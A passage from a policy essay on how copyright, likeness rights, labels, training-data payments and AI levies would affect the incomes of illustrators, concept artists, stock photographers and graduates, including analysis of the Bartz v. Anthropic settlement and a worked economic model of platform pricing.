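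Such a right would also bind people who draw by hand. Kat Von D, a tattooist, based a tattoo on a photograph of Miles Davis, and the photographer sued her. A jury decided that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026). If claimants no longer had to show similarity to a particular picture, many more artists could face suits like this one, and most could not afford to defend themselves through a trial and an appeal.

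Lawmakers could make a right over style apply only to generated pictures. The graduate could then still imitate the illustrator by hand, as students always have, but a publisher could not generate imitations by typing her name. Courts would still have to separate her style from the general manner of loose ink and watercolour, and decide who owned a style that an employee developed at work. If the employer owned it, the concept artist's studio could lay him off and then generate pictures in his style without his consent.

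### Likeness and the small print

A likeness right covers a person's face or voice, and sometimes their name. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law against distributing digital replicas that realistically but falsely depict someone without permission. A voice actor might depend on such a law for her living. An illustrator doesn't earn her living from her face or voice, so the law would help her mainly if it covered the use of her name in prompts. People used Greg Rutkowski's name this way to get imitations of his work.

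Artists can easily sign such rights away. In *Artists need copyright plus in the age of AI*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the Australian legal scholar Kathy Bowrey writes that, according to American lawyers, companies now ask artists to sign over their image, voice and likeness so that their reputation can support AI-generated content. Publishers have sent Australian authors very similar clauses. Australia has no comparable law protecting likeness, so a company there may not need the signature.

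Companies are already making deals over style, too, although copyright does not protect it. The American music publishers' association has an agreement with Udio, an AI music platform where people can rework music in the "distinct styles" of songwriters and artists. The association's head said Udio had accepted that it needed permission from publishers and labels, and he described creators as business partners. Whether a songwriter can refuse presumably depends on her contract.

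Bowrey uses the soprano Nellie Melba as a historical example. Early gramophone companies persuaded the British Parliament to give them their own copyright in recordings by pointing to their support for artists and the high fees they had to pay. Melba had negotiated such fees, along with the right to smash any recording she disliked. Most performers could not get those terms, but the companies' copyright covered their recordings too.

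Parliament could guard against this by banning the transfer of likeness and style rights, and by limiting each licence to a stated use and a short period. An illustrator who badly needed the job might still sign whatever the publisher sent, but when the licence ran out she could ask for more money or license her name to someone else.

### Labels

Labels leave everyone free to use a generator, and help people who prefer human work to find it. A publisher knows whether it hired an illustrator, but its readers usually don't. Suppose a publisher can generate a cover for almost nothing or pay an illustrator £1,750 for five days' work. If it prints 5,000 copies, the illustrator's cover adds 35p to the cost of each. Plenty of parents might pay an extra 35p for a picture book that a person had illustrated, but without a label they can't tell which book that is. The editor of a free newsletter can't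 recover the cost of an illustrator from sales, so a label would have to attract more readers or donations instead.

There is little evidence that buyers will pay more for human work. Artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey who sell directly to the public said that customers often valued human work and rejected AI, and that most conventions ban AI pictures from artists' stalls. One illustrator said many clients hired them partly because they didn't use generative AI. But these are artists' impressions of their customers, and the survey reports no prices. Labels did not stop AI pictures from displacing human ones in the stock marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. The displacement might have been worse without labels, but many customers must have been content with pictures they could see were generated.

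Labels also create extra work for honest artists. Jiang and colleagues quote one who now records most pieces in progress after seeing others falsely accused of using AI. Another said that art directors immediately blacklist illustrators they catch using it. An illustrator whose work is wrongly labelled as AI could therefore lose far more income than a 35p premium would bring her.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as human work. Photoshop now includes generative tools, and clients sometimes supply a generated sketch. If an illustrator paints a cover by hand from such a sketch, labelling it either "human-made" or "AI-generated" would mislead the reader. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark generated pictures in a form that software can detect. That mark is little use to a parent holding a printed book, and it would be lost when the illustrator repainted the picture.

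### Which of the four gets more work

The freelance illustrator has the most to gain from labels, because she works for publishers, who can spread her fee over thousands of copies. An American publisher also has some reason to prefer her picture of a fox to a generated one, even though it only licenses the picture. If the licence is exclusive, she can stop anyone else from printing her fox on mugs, but nobody could stop them from printing a generated one.

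The concept artist benefits most from the ownership rule. His studio wants to own its characters, so it has a reason to keep someone drawing them, though he may end up repainting generated designs. If the studio also owned his style, he could be worse off than he is now.

Stock customers never expected to be the only users of a picture, so the ownership rule barely helps the photographer. A style right would not protect a clean white background. Labels could help her with customers who need a photograph of something real, such as a particular street in Leeds, but she already competes with labelled AI pictures for everything else.

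The graduate is looking for small, low-paid jobs from clients who rarely care about owning the result. A broad right over artistic style would put him at risk, since he probably still draws a little like the illustrators he admires. He can label his work as human-made and film himself drawing it, but that won't win him a client who only wants the cheapest picture.

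## Payment for training: who receives it and what it does to demand for human work

AI companies have begun to pay for some of the works they copied. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, was due to make a first payment of $2,203.56 per book to authors and publishers in the week of 23 November 2026. Music labels, film studios and stock agencies have sold access to their collections. Most of this money goes to whoever owns the works. On some platforms, paying artists for training could lead customers to buy fewer pictures from them.

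### What Anthropic paid for

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay authors about $3,000 a book after using pirated copies to train Claude, but legally the payment was for the piracy, not the training. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but he refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of them from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. He let three authors sue on behalf of other rightsholders, but only over the downloading, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before trial.

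The terms appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. Anthropic denied wrongdoing, agreed to destroy the files, and stated that it had trained none of its commercially released language models on either library. In return, the rightsholders gave up their claims over its past use of the listed books, including any training. Anthropic got no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over its models' outputs.

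The settlement is therefore a poor guide to what training is worth. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought a copy of each book and trained on it would owe the authors nothing more. Illustrators would also struggle to make the authors' argument, because developers collected most of their training images from public web pages, where artists and their clients had posted them.

### Which books qualified

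*What does the biggest AI copyright payout in history actually change* (May, 2026) calls the terms of Anthropic's payout "less reassuring" than its size. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million copies of books, but only 482,460 works were on the list of those eligible. Each work needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. It also had to be registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Many of the copies were duplicates or foreign editions, but many others were books that nobody had registered in time.

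Some authors missed out on payment from the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement because their publishers had failed to register their books. Macmillan offered to make up the money its own authors had lost this way, and the Authors Guild hopes other publishers will do the same. People with no book on the settlement's list could do little about being excluded. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement, and that the court declined to consider those objections.

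The strict rules are also why the payments are so large. The $1.5 billion comes to $3,109 for each of the 482,460 works, but it would have been $214 each if divided among all seven million copies.

### Lawyers, publishers and authors

The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) granted the lawyers' fee request only in part. They had asked for 12.5% of the fund and got $101.5 million, or 6.8%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the works, an unusually high 91%. After fees, expenses and a reserve for running the scheme, the payment is about $3,127 for each claimed work, regardless of how many copies it sold.

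For most books still in print, the author and the publisher each get half unless their contract says otherwise, so the author of one book gets about $1,564. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and stands to receive about $21 million. Many authors resented the publishers' share because the publishers had not written the books. One reader replied on Writer Beware's site that half is far more generous than an ordinary royalty. That is true, but under a royalty agreement the publisher earns its share by printing and selling the book. Authors who have regained their rights keep the whole payment, and publishers keep all of it for works made for hire.

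The authors sued in 2024 and waited more than two years for payment. The judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, and the November payments covered about 70% of what each book was due. The rest depends on a final instalment that Anthropic owed within 30 days of its mid-November stock-market flotation.

### Where illustrators stood

Very few illustrators can expect any payment from the Anthropic settlement. SFWA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement* (2025), from an American association of science fiction and fantasy writers, says that for practical purposes the settlement covers only text. Claimants had to own the right to reproduce the book or have given that right to a publisher in exchange for royalties.

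Translators are the closest parallel to cover illustrators. The Authors Guild told translators that those who earn royalties could claim, but those paid a lump sum would get nothing because they have no continuing stake in the book's sales. An illustrator who charged £1,750 to paint a fox for the cover is in much the same position. She may have kept the copyright in her painting, but that gives her no right to reproduce the book. The Guild similarly told writers with a short story in an anthology that the publisher's registration usually doesn't cover individual stories, so each would need its own registration and its own ISBN, which a cover painting doesn't have.

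The illustrator of a picture book may do better. Illustrators often share royalties with the writer, and the settlement divides the authors' half equally among co-authors who make valid claims. If she counted as a co-author, she and the writer would each get about $782. Whether she was paid at all would depend on a contract she had signed years earlier for other reasons.

### Licences and contributor funds

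Companies that want to avoid a lawsuit can buy permission in advance. Spotify has signed deals with the three major record labels that let it train AI tools on their music, according to an essay on the website Bot Populi. The essay describes the musicians' share as nominal but gives no figures. The film studio Lionsgate has let Runway train on its films, but the artists suing Runway in *Andersen* have received no such offer for their pictures, as far as is publicly known.

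Stock agencies come closer to paying the creator, because their contributors usually own their pictures and already receive royalties. Shutterstock runs a Contributor Fund for this purpose. A contributor's payment from such a fund depends heavily on the size of the library. If an agency earned $100 million from AI developers, passed on 33% (the share Adobe pays on ordinary sales) and divided it equally among 500 million pictures, each picture would earn 6.6 cents. The stock photographer would get $396 if the agency held all 6,000 of her pictures.

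That is twice what she would lose in a year at Adobe's lowest rate if generated pictures took a fifth of her downloads. If she lost all her downloads, she would lose $990. Stock photographers can gain more than they lose because each sale was worth so little. An illustrator who loses one £1,750 cover commission would need payment for tens of thousands of pictures to make up for it, which is more than any illustrator has drawn.

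### Twenty cents a picture

The same problem arises with much larger sums. If a $1 billion pool, two-thirds the size of the Anthropic settlement, were split equally among five billion images, about as many as LAION indexed, each image would earn 20 cents. An artist with 400 images in the collection would get $80, or about £60, before any deduction for the cost of finding her.

British illustrators who could put a figure on the work they had lost to AI typically lost at least £2,500 in a year, and the $80 would cover less than 3% of that. For an illustrator's payment to reach £2,500, the pool would have to hold more than $40 billion. It would need that much every year because the commissions are lost every year, but a developer may pay for training only once.

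The Anthropic settlement paid about 15,000 times as much per book as each of these pictures would earn. This is partly because a book takes longer to make than a photograph, but mainly because the books were few and registered, so a court could have awarded at least $750 for each. At that rate, five billion registered pictures would cost $3.75 trillion, which no company could pay.

Paying the same amount for every image is cheap to administer, but a holiday snapshot then earns as much as a painting that took a week. If the fund also pays for new pictures, contributors have a reason to upload thousands of slight variations, and perhaps to generate them with AI.

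Paying for quality would help professional artists. Suppose 50 million of the five billion images are professional work, and the fund counts each of them as ten ordinary images. A professional image then earns $1.83, and the artist's 400 images earn her about $734. If the fund paid only for professional work, she would get $20 an image, or $8,000. That would make up for a year or two of lost commissions, but somebody would have to decide which images were professional. Picture libraries and studios would also receive many of the payments, because they would own many of the images that qualified.

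Payment could instead depend on *use*, meaning how much each picture contributes to the generator's output. Developers can't yet reliably trace a generated image back to particular pictures among billions, but they can count how often users name each artist in their prompts. If the whole $1 billion were divided in proportion to those counts, an artist who received one in a million of the mentions would get $1,000. An illustrator whom nobody named would get nothing, even if the generator had learned a good deal about watercolour from her.

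The third possibility is to pay in proportion to *sales*, which an agency already records. If the pictures in the pool earned $10 billion in licence fees last year, the fund could add ten cents to every dollar. An artist who earned $5,000 from licences would get $500. If generated pictures then halved her sales, her payment would fall to $250 the next year, just when she needed more help.

None of these rules measures what an artist has lost. To measure that, a fund would have to look at her commissions. It would then be compensating her for lost work, and her old pictures would be irrelevant to the payment.

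### When payment for training reduces sales

These calculations treat an artist's sales as fixed, but a company that pays for training may change how it sells her pictures. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of a platform much like a stock library. The platform sells pictures by human creators alongside those from its own generator, which is trained on the creators' work. The model's payment scheme is inspired by Shutterstock's Contributor Fund.

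The model has two creators, L and H, and customers rate H's pictures more highly. It compares two sets of rules. Under the first, creators who want to sell on the platform must let it train on their pictures for free. Under the second, they may refuse, and the platform shares its AI revenue with those who agree.

Customers differ in taste, which the model represents as a position *x* on a line from 0 to 1. L is at 0 and H is at 1. Each customer buys whatever gives her the most value after paying for it, or nothing if every option would leave her worse off:

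*U*ₗ = *q*ₗ − *P* − *x* (buying from L)

*U*ₕ = *q*ₕ − *P* − (1 − *x*) (buying from H)

*U*ₐᵢ = *q*ₐᵢ − *P*ₐᵢ − κ (generating a picture)

Here *q* is quality, *P* is the single price the platform charges for either creator's pictures, and *P*ₐᵢ is the price of a generated one. The terms *x* and 1 − *x* are what the customer loses because a creator's picture isn't quite to her taste. A generated picture can suit her exactly, and κ is the effort she must put into the prompt to get it. If the platform trains on both creators' pictures, κ is zero. If it trains on only one creator's, κ is the customer's distance from that creator, and if it trains on neither's, κ is 1.

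Training also improves the generated pictures. Their quality is *q*ₐᵢ = *q*₀ + ½*q*ₗ + ½*q*ₕ, where *q*₀ is the quality the generator could reach without the platform's pictures. If a creator leaves, her pictures leave the training data and her term disappears from the sum.

Creator *j* sells *D*ⱼ pictures and receives a share α of the revenue. Before her own costs, she earns:

*V*ⱼ = α*D*ⱼ*P* (no payment for training)

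*V*ⱼ = α(*D*ⱼ*P* + ½*D*ₐᵢ*P*ₐᵢ) (payment, if both creators contribute)

Staying on the platform costs a creator φ*q*ⱼ, and she leaves if she would earn less than that. The platform keeps the rest of the revenue, including all revenue from generated pictures under the first set of rules. The platform sets its prices first, then creators decide whether to stay and contribute, and finally customers buy.

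### A worked case

Luo and colleagues plot an example with *q*ₕ = 0.7, *q*ₗ = 0.4, α = 0.3 and *q*₀ = 0. They set φ at about 0.0129, half the highest level at which both creators would have stayed before AI. H's quality is 1.75 times L's, below the model's limit of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Without that limit, the platform might have sold only H's pictures even before it had a generator.

This example uses 1,000 customers and a scale on which 1 means £100. L's picture is worth £40 to the customer whose taste it suits best, and 10p less to each successive customer along the line. H's picture is worth £70 to her keenest customer, and its value falls in the same way. A picture from a generator trained on both is worth £55 to every customer. Staying costs L £516.

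Before the platform has a generator, it charges £27.50 for human pictures. L sells 125, H sells 425, and the other 450 customers buy nothing.

When the platform adds the generator and pays nothing for training, it charges £55 for a generated picture, the most anyone will pay. It keeps all of that, but only 70% of the price of a picture by L. It would therefore like L's customers to switch, and it can make them do so by raising the price of human pictures. But L will leave if she sells too few. She sells *q*ₗ − *P*, as a share of all customers, so the platform has to keep α*P*(*q*ₗ − *P*) from falling below φ*q*ₗ. The highest price that does so is

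*P* = ½(*q*ₗ + √(*q*ₗ² − 4φ*q*ₗ/α)) ≈ 0.351

or about £35.10. At that price L sells 49 pictures, and her 30% comes to £516, exactly what it costs her to stay. At £38 she would sell only 20 and earn £228, so she would leave. The generated pictures would then be worse and harder to prompt, and the platform could make at most £8,575. If she stays, it makes about £42,890. It preserves her 49 sales because it needs her pictures for training.

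Payment removes that reason, because L now receives 15% of the price of every generated picture, or £8.25, and will stay even if she sells nothing herself. The platform can therefore raise the price of human pictures as far as it likes. It still wants to sell some of H's, but only for more than the £55 it could get for a generated one. H's keenest customer would pay £70, so the most profitable price is halfway between the two, at £62.50, which nobody will pay for a picture by L.

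| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, payment for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price of a human picture** | £27.50 | £35.10 | £62.50 |
| **Price of a generated picture** | – | £55 | £55 |
| **L's sales** | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| **H's sales** | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| **Generated pictures sold** | – | 602 | 925 |
| **L's earnings after costs** | £520 | £0 | £7,120 |
| **H's earnings after costs** | £2,600 | £2,770 | £8,140 |
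| **Platform's profit** | £10,590 | £42,890 | £38,890 |
| **Customers' gain** | £9,810 | £6,210 | £280 |

The customers' gain is what the pictures are worth to them minus what they pay. The generator's quality and cost are the same in the last two columns, so L loses her remaining sales only because the platform has raised the price of human work.

### Who gains and who loses

Both creators earn more when the platform pays for training, although they sell fewer pictures. Customers lose nearly all their gain, because most now buy a generated picture at the highest price they would accept. The platform loses about £4,000, so in this case it would pay only if the law required it. If staying cost the creators more, the platform would have to charge less for human pictures to keep L without paying for training, and it might then prefer to pay.

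The total gain across all parties rises from about £51,870 to £54,430, because generated pictures suit customers' tastes better than L's did. An economist who cared only about the total would recommend payment, and so might L, who is £7,120 better off. But a government that introduced payment to keep illustrators drawing would find that one had stopped selling and the other had lost nearly four-fifths of her sales.

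The gap widens as AI improves. Without payment, the platform charges more for generated pictures as they get better but doesn't change the price of human ones, so the creators sell as many as before. With payment, it raises both prices. Once the generator's own quality reaches £15 in the worked case, a generated picture is as good as H's best, and all 1,000 sales are of generated pictures. Each creator then earns £10,500 before costs, all of it for her data, and the customers gain nothing.

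Luo and colleagues also consider a generator that is harder to steer, so that customers must put effort into prompting even after it has trained on both creators' pictures. By their formula, L still sells nothing if that effort costs a customer less than about £36. Between £36 and £55 she starts to sell again, and above £55 nobody buys a generated picture. A generator that is hard to use therefore protects artists better than payment does, though image generators have been getting easier to use.

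In another extension, L's pictures add less to the generator's quality than H's do. Even if her pictures add almost nothing, L still loses all her sales, and she still gets paid because the two creators split the money equally. The platform also still needs her pictures to make prompting easy for customers with tastes like hers.

If the platform divides the money by quality instead, prices and sales in the worked case stay the same, but L's payment falls from £7,630 to £5,550 and H gets the difference. If L's pictures also add little to the generator, her payment may no longer cover the cost of staying. A rule that rewards quality could therefore drive out the creators who most need the money.

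### How far the model applies

The model's result depends on creators being able to threaten to leave and take their pictures out of the generator, which few artists can do. The assumption is plausible for a stock library whose training licences expire, or one that needs a steady supply of new pictures. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if the platform can keep using old pictures for ever, it has less reason to protect creators' sales, whether or not it pays them for training.

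Developers of general image generators have even less reason. A company that scraped the fox from a bookshop's website doesn't sell the illustrator's work or set her prices, so it loses nothing when she gives up illustration. Paying her would therefore not reduce her sales in the way the model describes. The warning applies to stock agencies with their own generators, such as Adobe and Shutterstock, and isn't an argument against making the developer of Stable Diffusion pay.

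Even at a stock agency, one photographer among many thousands has little influence. L supplies half the training pictures, so the platform needs to keep her, but an agency with 500 million pictures would lose little if the stock photographer withdrew her 6,000. Without payment for training, the agency would protect sales only if low earnings threatened to drive out a large group of contributors at once, such as everyone who photographs food. The stock photographer also could not expect half of the creators' share of AI revenue. L's £7,120 shows only the direction of the effect and is not a forecast of anyone's income.

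The model also does not address whether anyone would keep making pictures, because it compares prices and sales at a single moment and holds the creators' quality fixed. If L earns the same from her old pictures whether or not she takes new ones, she may stop, and the generator would have less new work to learn from. A platform that noticed this might start paying for new pictures made specially for training, which would give photographers some work again, with the generator's owner as their customer.

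### Who gets a cheque

The freelance illustrator would get $60 for her 300 pictures at 20 cents each, about what she earns in an hour at her day rate. Under a settlement like Anthropic's, she would get nothing for a cover she had licensed for a flat fee, but she might get several hundred dollars for a picture book that earned her royalties. She negotiates her own fees with publishers, so payment for training wouldn't lead a platform to raise her prices and drive away her clients, but it also wouldn't bring back any clients she has lost.

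Any payment for the concept artist's drawings goes to his studio, and a rule that rewarded quality would only increase what the studio received. To get a share, he would have to negotiate it through his employment contract, which he signed before anyone was buying training data.

The stock photographer does best. At 20 cents a picture, she would receive $1,200, more than the $300 to $990 she earns from downloads each year. She also has the most reason to worry about the effect Luo and colleagues describe, because her agencies set her prices and can sell their own generated pictures in place of hers. If the agencies paid her $1,200 every year, she would have more money than before even if her downloads fell to zero. But a single payment of $1,200 would replace four years of lost sales if she earns $300 a year, and little more than one year if she earns $990.

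The graduate has no pictures in anybody's training data and so receives nothing under any of these rules. He could upload his student drawings to a stock library and wait for a share of its fund, but at 6.6 cents each, a hundred drawings would earn him $6.60.

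## Levies, statutory payments and public funds

Governments could replace artists' right to refuse with a remuneration right. Developers could then train on any picture they had lawful access to, provided they paid a price fixed by law. A company that can't trace the owners of two billion pictures would probably welcome this, and so might an artist who would rather have £500 than a veto she can't enforce. An artist who objects to training at any price would lose the right to refuse it.

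When lawmakers let developers use pictures without permission in return for a payment, they can direct the money to the people who made the pictures instead of the copyright owners. They can even direct it to artists whose pictures no developer has used.

### Charging for training or for the finished service

In *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes*, Geiger (2025) proposes that the EU abolish its opt-out and let companies train commercial models on protected works without permission, in exchange for a payment owed only to human authors. He suggests that collecting societies might claim the money on every author's behalf, which would make it harder for a publisher to take an illustrator's share. Authors could still object on moral grounds to some uses, for example if a company trained a model on their drawings to produce racist ones. In *Elaborating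 a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI*, Geiger derived a duty to pay authors from the UN covenant.

Geiger cites as precedent a 1971 ruling by West Germany's constitutional court. The court accepted that the public interest could override an author's right to forbid the use of a work in a schoolbook, but not that the author had to provide the work for free.

Senftleben (2025), in *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration*, would let developers train free of charge but make them pay a levy when they sell the finished service. A company would owe the levy if its system's output could substitute for human work. Nobody would have to prove that a particular work was in the training data or that a client had dropped a particular illustrator. In an earlier paper, *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), Senftleben proposed that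 collecting societies put the money into social and cultural funds for human authors, much as American record companies once paid into a fund for live musicians.

Senftleben takes the wording of his rule from a 1996 treaty on music, which entitles performers and record producers to "a single equitable remuneration" when a radio station plays their records, although they can't stop it from doing so. But the station uses the performer's own recording, whereas an AI-generated image may copy nothing that anyone owns. To justify a charge in that case, Senftleben turns to the old idea of the *domaine public payant*, or paying public domain, under which a publisher that sold a novel whose copyright had expired would pay a fee to support living writers. The West German government included the idea in a copyright bill in the 1960s, but parliament did not enact it.

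Geiger doubts that a paying public domain would attract much support. He also prefers to charge for training because that would settle whether training is legal and because Europe already has experience with schemes that permit copying and charge for it. Senftleben would legalise training too, so the first reason doesn't favour Geiger's design over his. Geiger concedes that a levy on services works better for models trained outside the EU. A company that trains its model in Virginia may copy nothing in Europe but still sell its services there.

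Senftleben's levy also addresses lost work better than Geiger's scheme does. A developer that trained only on public-domain pictures would owe nothing under Geiger's scheme, however many illustrators it put out of work, but would owe as much as any competitor with the same sales under Senftleben's. Josef Drexl, a German legal scholar, also wants a levy for the press and creative workers that would apply whether AI reproduced their work or only displaced it, according to heise online's *Legal scholars*.

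### A right that artists can't sign away

Creators now often sign contracts that give them a single fee and no share of later profits. In *Media and creative workers call for new laws to enforce remuneration rights*, the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, an Australian union, calls for an "inalienable" right to payment whenever somebody broadcasts or publicly communicates a creator's work. Creators could sell the copyright and still keep this right. The union wants the right to payment to cover AI training too.

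*Generative AI and Copyright* (Lucchi, 2025), a study commissioned by the European Parliament, proposed a similar remedy. It combined a new exception for AI training with a payment right that could not be waived, according to Tabor in *European Parliament Demands Unwaivable Right to Fair Pay for Creators*. This was an outside professor's recommendation, not a demand by Parliament, as Tabor's headline suggests. Rightsholders would also be paid under the proposal, so a studio could collect alongside its artists.

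An unwaivable right can't stop a client from offering a lower fee for new work. If a publisher expects an illustrator to receive £50 from AI companies for a cover, it might cut its fee from £1,750 to £1,700, and an illustrator desperate for work might accept. But the publisher can't do this for covers it has already paid for, which are the ones used to train today's generators. The right would therefore be most valuable for old work, and artists would have to bargain to keep its value for new work.

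MEAA says the right could add tens of thousands a year to creators' incomes when combined with licensing, watermarking and tracking. That may be realistic for an actor whose old series still sell around the world, but it seems much less realistic for an illustrator. The union gives no rate or sharing rule against which to check the estimate.

The legal scholar Kathy Bowrey has also argued that artists need more than copyright. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) presents Copyright Plus, the framework named after that argument, as a way to treat Australian creators more fairly without rolling back AI. Bowrey's history of the gramophone companies describes how they won their own copyright by pointing to what they paid singers like Melba. That history is a good reason to write the creator's share into the law itself.

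### A permit and a separate fund

The fourth design separates the payment from copyright. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, proposes a paid permit for AI companies to train in Australia, which its chief executive explains in *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (The Strategist, 2026). The permit would give a company legal certainty that copyright did not restrict its training, and the government would help the company connect new data centres to the power supply. In return, the company would pay a fee into the government's general revenue, respect opt-outs by Australian rightsholders and meet other conditions.

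A separate fund would pay creators, modelled on Australia's *public lending right*, which compensates authors and publishers for sales they lose when libraries lend their books. The government could set the fund's size and rules without working out what was in any company's training data.

The separation makes the scheme simple to run but leaves artists dependent on each year's budget. The government could keep any increase in permit fees, or cut the fund to save money while still selling permits. Good Ancestors published the plan in June 2026, and Morrow reports that the Australian government ruled out copyright exemptions for AI a month later. The chief executive calls the permit the opposite of an exemption because companies would have to pay for it. A rightsholder might not see much difference, since in either case a company could train on her work without asking.

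| | What triggers the charge | Who pays | Who qualifies | How the money is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment for training** | Commercial training on protected works | AI developers | Human authors | Through collecting societies |
| **Levy on AI services** | Sale of AI services that can replace human work | AI providers | Human authors as a group | Through social and cultural funds |
| **Unwaivable payment right** | Broadcast, public communication or AI training | Companies that use the work | Creators, even if they have sold the copyright | Not specified |
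| **Permit and separate fund** | Training in Australia | Developers pay the state, which pays the fund | Creators and rightsholders | For the government to decide |

### Proposals that combine these designs

Open Future published the most detailed hybrid in November 2026. A company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from selling access to any model trained on publicly available content, wherever the training took place. In exchange, rightsholders could no longer opt out. Most of the money would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies. Authors and performers would have a guaranteed share and a claim they could not waive. Libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects would get a fixed share too.

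Open Future consulted two AI developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, on the plan. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already called for a levy on the revenue of every company selling AI models in Europe, including foreign ones. The money would go to a fund that would invest in new content and support the cultural sector. A European developer has an interest in ending opt-outs and in a levy that its American and Chinese competitors would also pay. That doesn't make the levy a bad idea, and Mensch's support suggests that part of the industry could accept one.

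In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access, with no opt-out, in return for paying a share of their revenue to a central collecting body. The proposal was a working paper for public comment and had no legal force. The money would go to copyright holders, so an employed artist would receive a share only if the studio passed it on.

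*Extended collective licensing* leaves illustrators more control than a compulsory licence does. A collecting society that represents many illustrators agrees a licence with a developer, and the law extends it to illustrators who never joined. An illustrator can withdraw her pictures, but if she does nothing, the society licenses them and owes her a share. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) would add a guaranteed share for authors, so that the split does not depend on the goodwill of intermediaries. Spain's government drafted a scheme of this kind in 2024 and later withdrew it. The right to withdraw could benefit illustrators who read legal notices, though it is no easier to enforce than the European opt-out. For those who never read them, the result is almost the same as under a compulsory licence.

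### Working out a payment

Under any of these schemes, an artist's payment depends on how much money comes in and how the fund divides it:

*Payment* = (*R* × *t* − *C*) × *w* / *W*

*R* is the revenue on which the government charges the levy, *t* is the levy rate and *C* is the cost of running the scheme. The artist has *w* points under the sharing rule, and *W* is the total number of points held by everyone who qualifies.

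Suppose British customers spend £1 billion a year on AI image services and Parliament imposes a 5% levy on that spending, raising £50 million a year. If collection and distribution cost £5 million, £45 million is left for artists. To compare all four, imagine each lives in a country with an identical scheme.

One possible rule gives a point for each picture developers have trained on. If 900 million pictures qualify, each earns 5p. A second rule gives a point to each person now working as an artist. If 90,000 people qualify, each gets £500. The concept artist has made thousands of drawings, and the table assumes 3,000.

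| | One point per past picture | One point per working artist |
|---|---|---|
| **Freelance illustrator** | £15 | £500 |
| **Concept artist** | £150, to him or to his studio | £500 |
| **Stock photographer** | £300 | £500 |
| **Graduate** | £0 | £500, if he qualifies |

The first rule pays more for a large back catalogue. It also pays people who gave up art years ago and companies that bought pictures from them. The second rule ignores the back catalogue and can pay somebody who has never sold a drawing.

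Illustrators who could give a figure typically lost £2,500 or more in a year, and neither payment comes close to replacing that. To pay every working artist £2,500, the fund would need £225 million after costs. If costs stayed at a tenth of the money collected, Parliament would have to charge 25%. If the fund paid by the picture instead, it would need £7.5 billion for the illustrator to receive £2,500, more than seven times what customers had spent.

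A fund that pays working artists needs a test of who qualifies. Parliament might require £5,000 of income from art in the past year. That would exclude a recent graduate, and also an established illustrator whose clients had nearly all switched to AI. Averaging income over five years would make the illustrator eligible, but not the graduate. If the fund accepted anyone with a portfolio, hobbyists would apply too, and with 900,000 recipients each would get £50.

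A better rule might reserve some money for people at the start of their careers. A tenth of the £45 million would give £500 each to 9,000 newcomers, and the 90,000 established artists would still get £450 each. The fund could require newcomers to have a relevant qualification or a first paid commission, and stop paying them from this reserve after three years.

The fund could also give more to the kinds of work that AI is replacing fastest. In *Protecting Human Creativity in AI-Generated Music*, Jacques and Flynn propose a royalty fund for British music, run by musicians' own organisations, that would protect the genres most at risk from AI. An equivalent fund for images might favour stock photography and small editorial drawings over wedding photography. It would need regular evidence of displacement, and every group of artists would have a reason to exaggerate its losses.

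Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, would go further and compensate each creator for what she had lost. Under his proposal, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Involuntary Credit*, developers could train on anything without permission, but creators whose losses passed a threshold could recover the difference between what they would have earned if the AI had never existed and what they did earn. The proposal is right to focus on lost income. But Brinsa points out that a novelist would have to pay an expert to prove the loss when she had already lost the income. An illustrator who had lost £4,000 could easily spend that much on the proof, and the graduate would have no loss to prove.

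### What older schemes have paid

Many European countries let people copy music and films for private use, and they charge makers or importers of phones, discs and other storage devices for the copying. These *private copying levies* raised about €600 million a year on average between 2007 and 2015 in 31 countries surveyed, according to figures in *Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI*. By 2018 the worldwide total was €1,046 million, nearly all of it in Europe.

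The levies show that governments can collect large sums for copying that nobody can track. They are weaker evidence that creators can live on the proceeds. Even if two million creators had shared the whole 2018 total equally, each would have received €523 before costs. Producers and other rightsholders also take a good part of the money. According to a summary of a talk on Infojustice, a website about copyright policy, Geiger said that schemes of this type sometimes split the proceeds equally between authors and producers. He sees no obstacle to giving creators all of the money from an AI scheme. Film studios and record labels, which are used to receiving half, would no doubt oppose this.

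Countries do not have to pay all of the money to individuals. Austria required collecting societies to spend half of their private copying income on social and cultural institutions for authors and performers. Amazon challenged this, and the EU's Court of Justice held that it could be lawful if the institutions benefited the people entitled to the money and did not discriminate against foreigners. The court reasoned that nobody could calculate each author's loss from private copying. Most individual losses of work to AI cannot be calculated either, so the judgment makes Senftleben's cultural funds look legally feasible in the EU.

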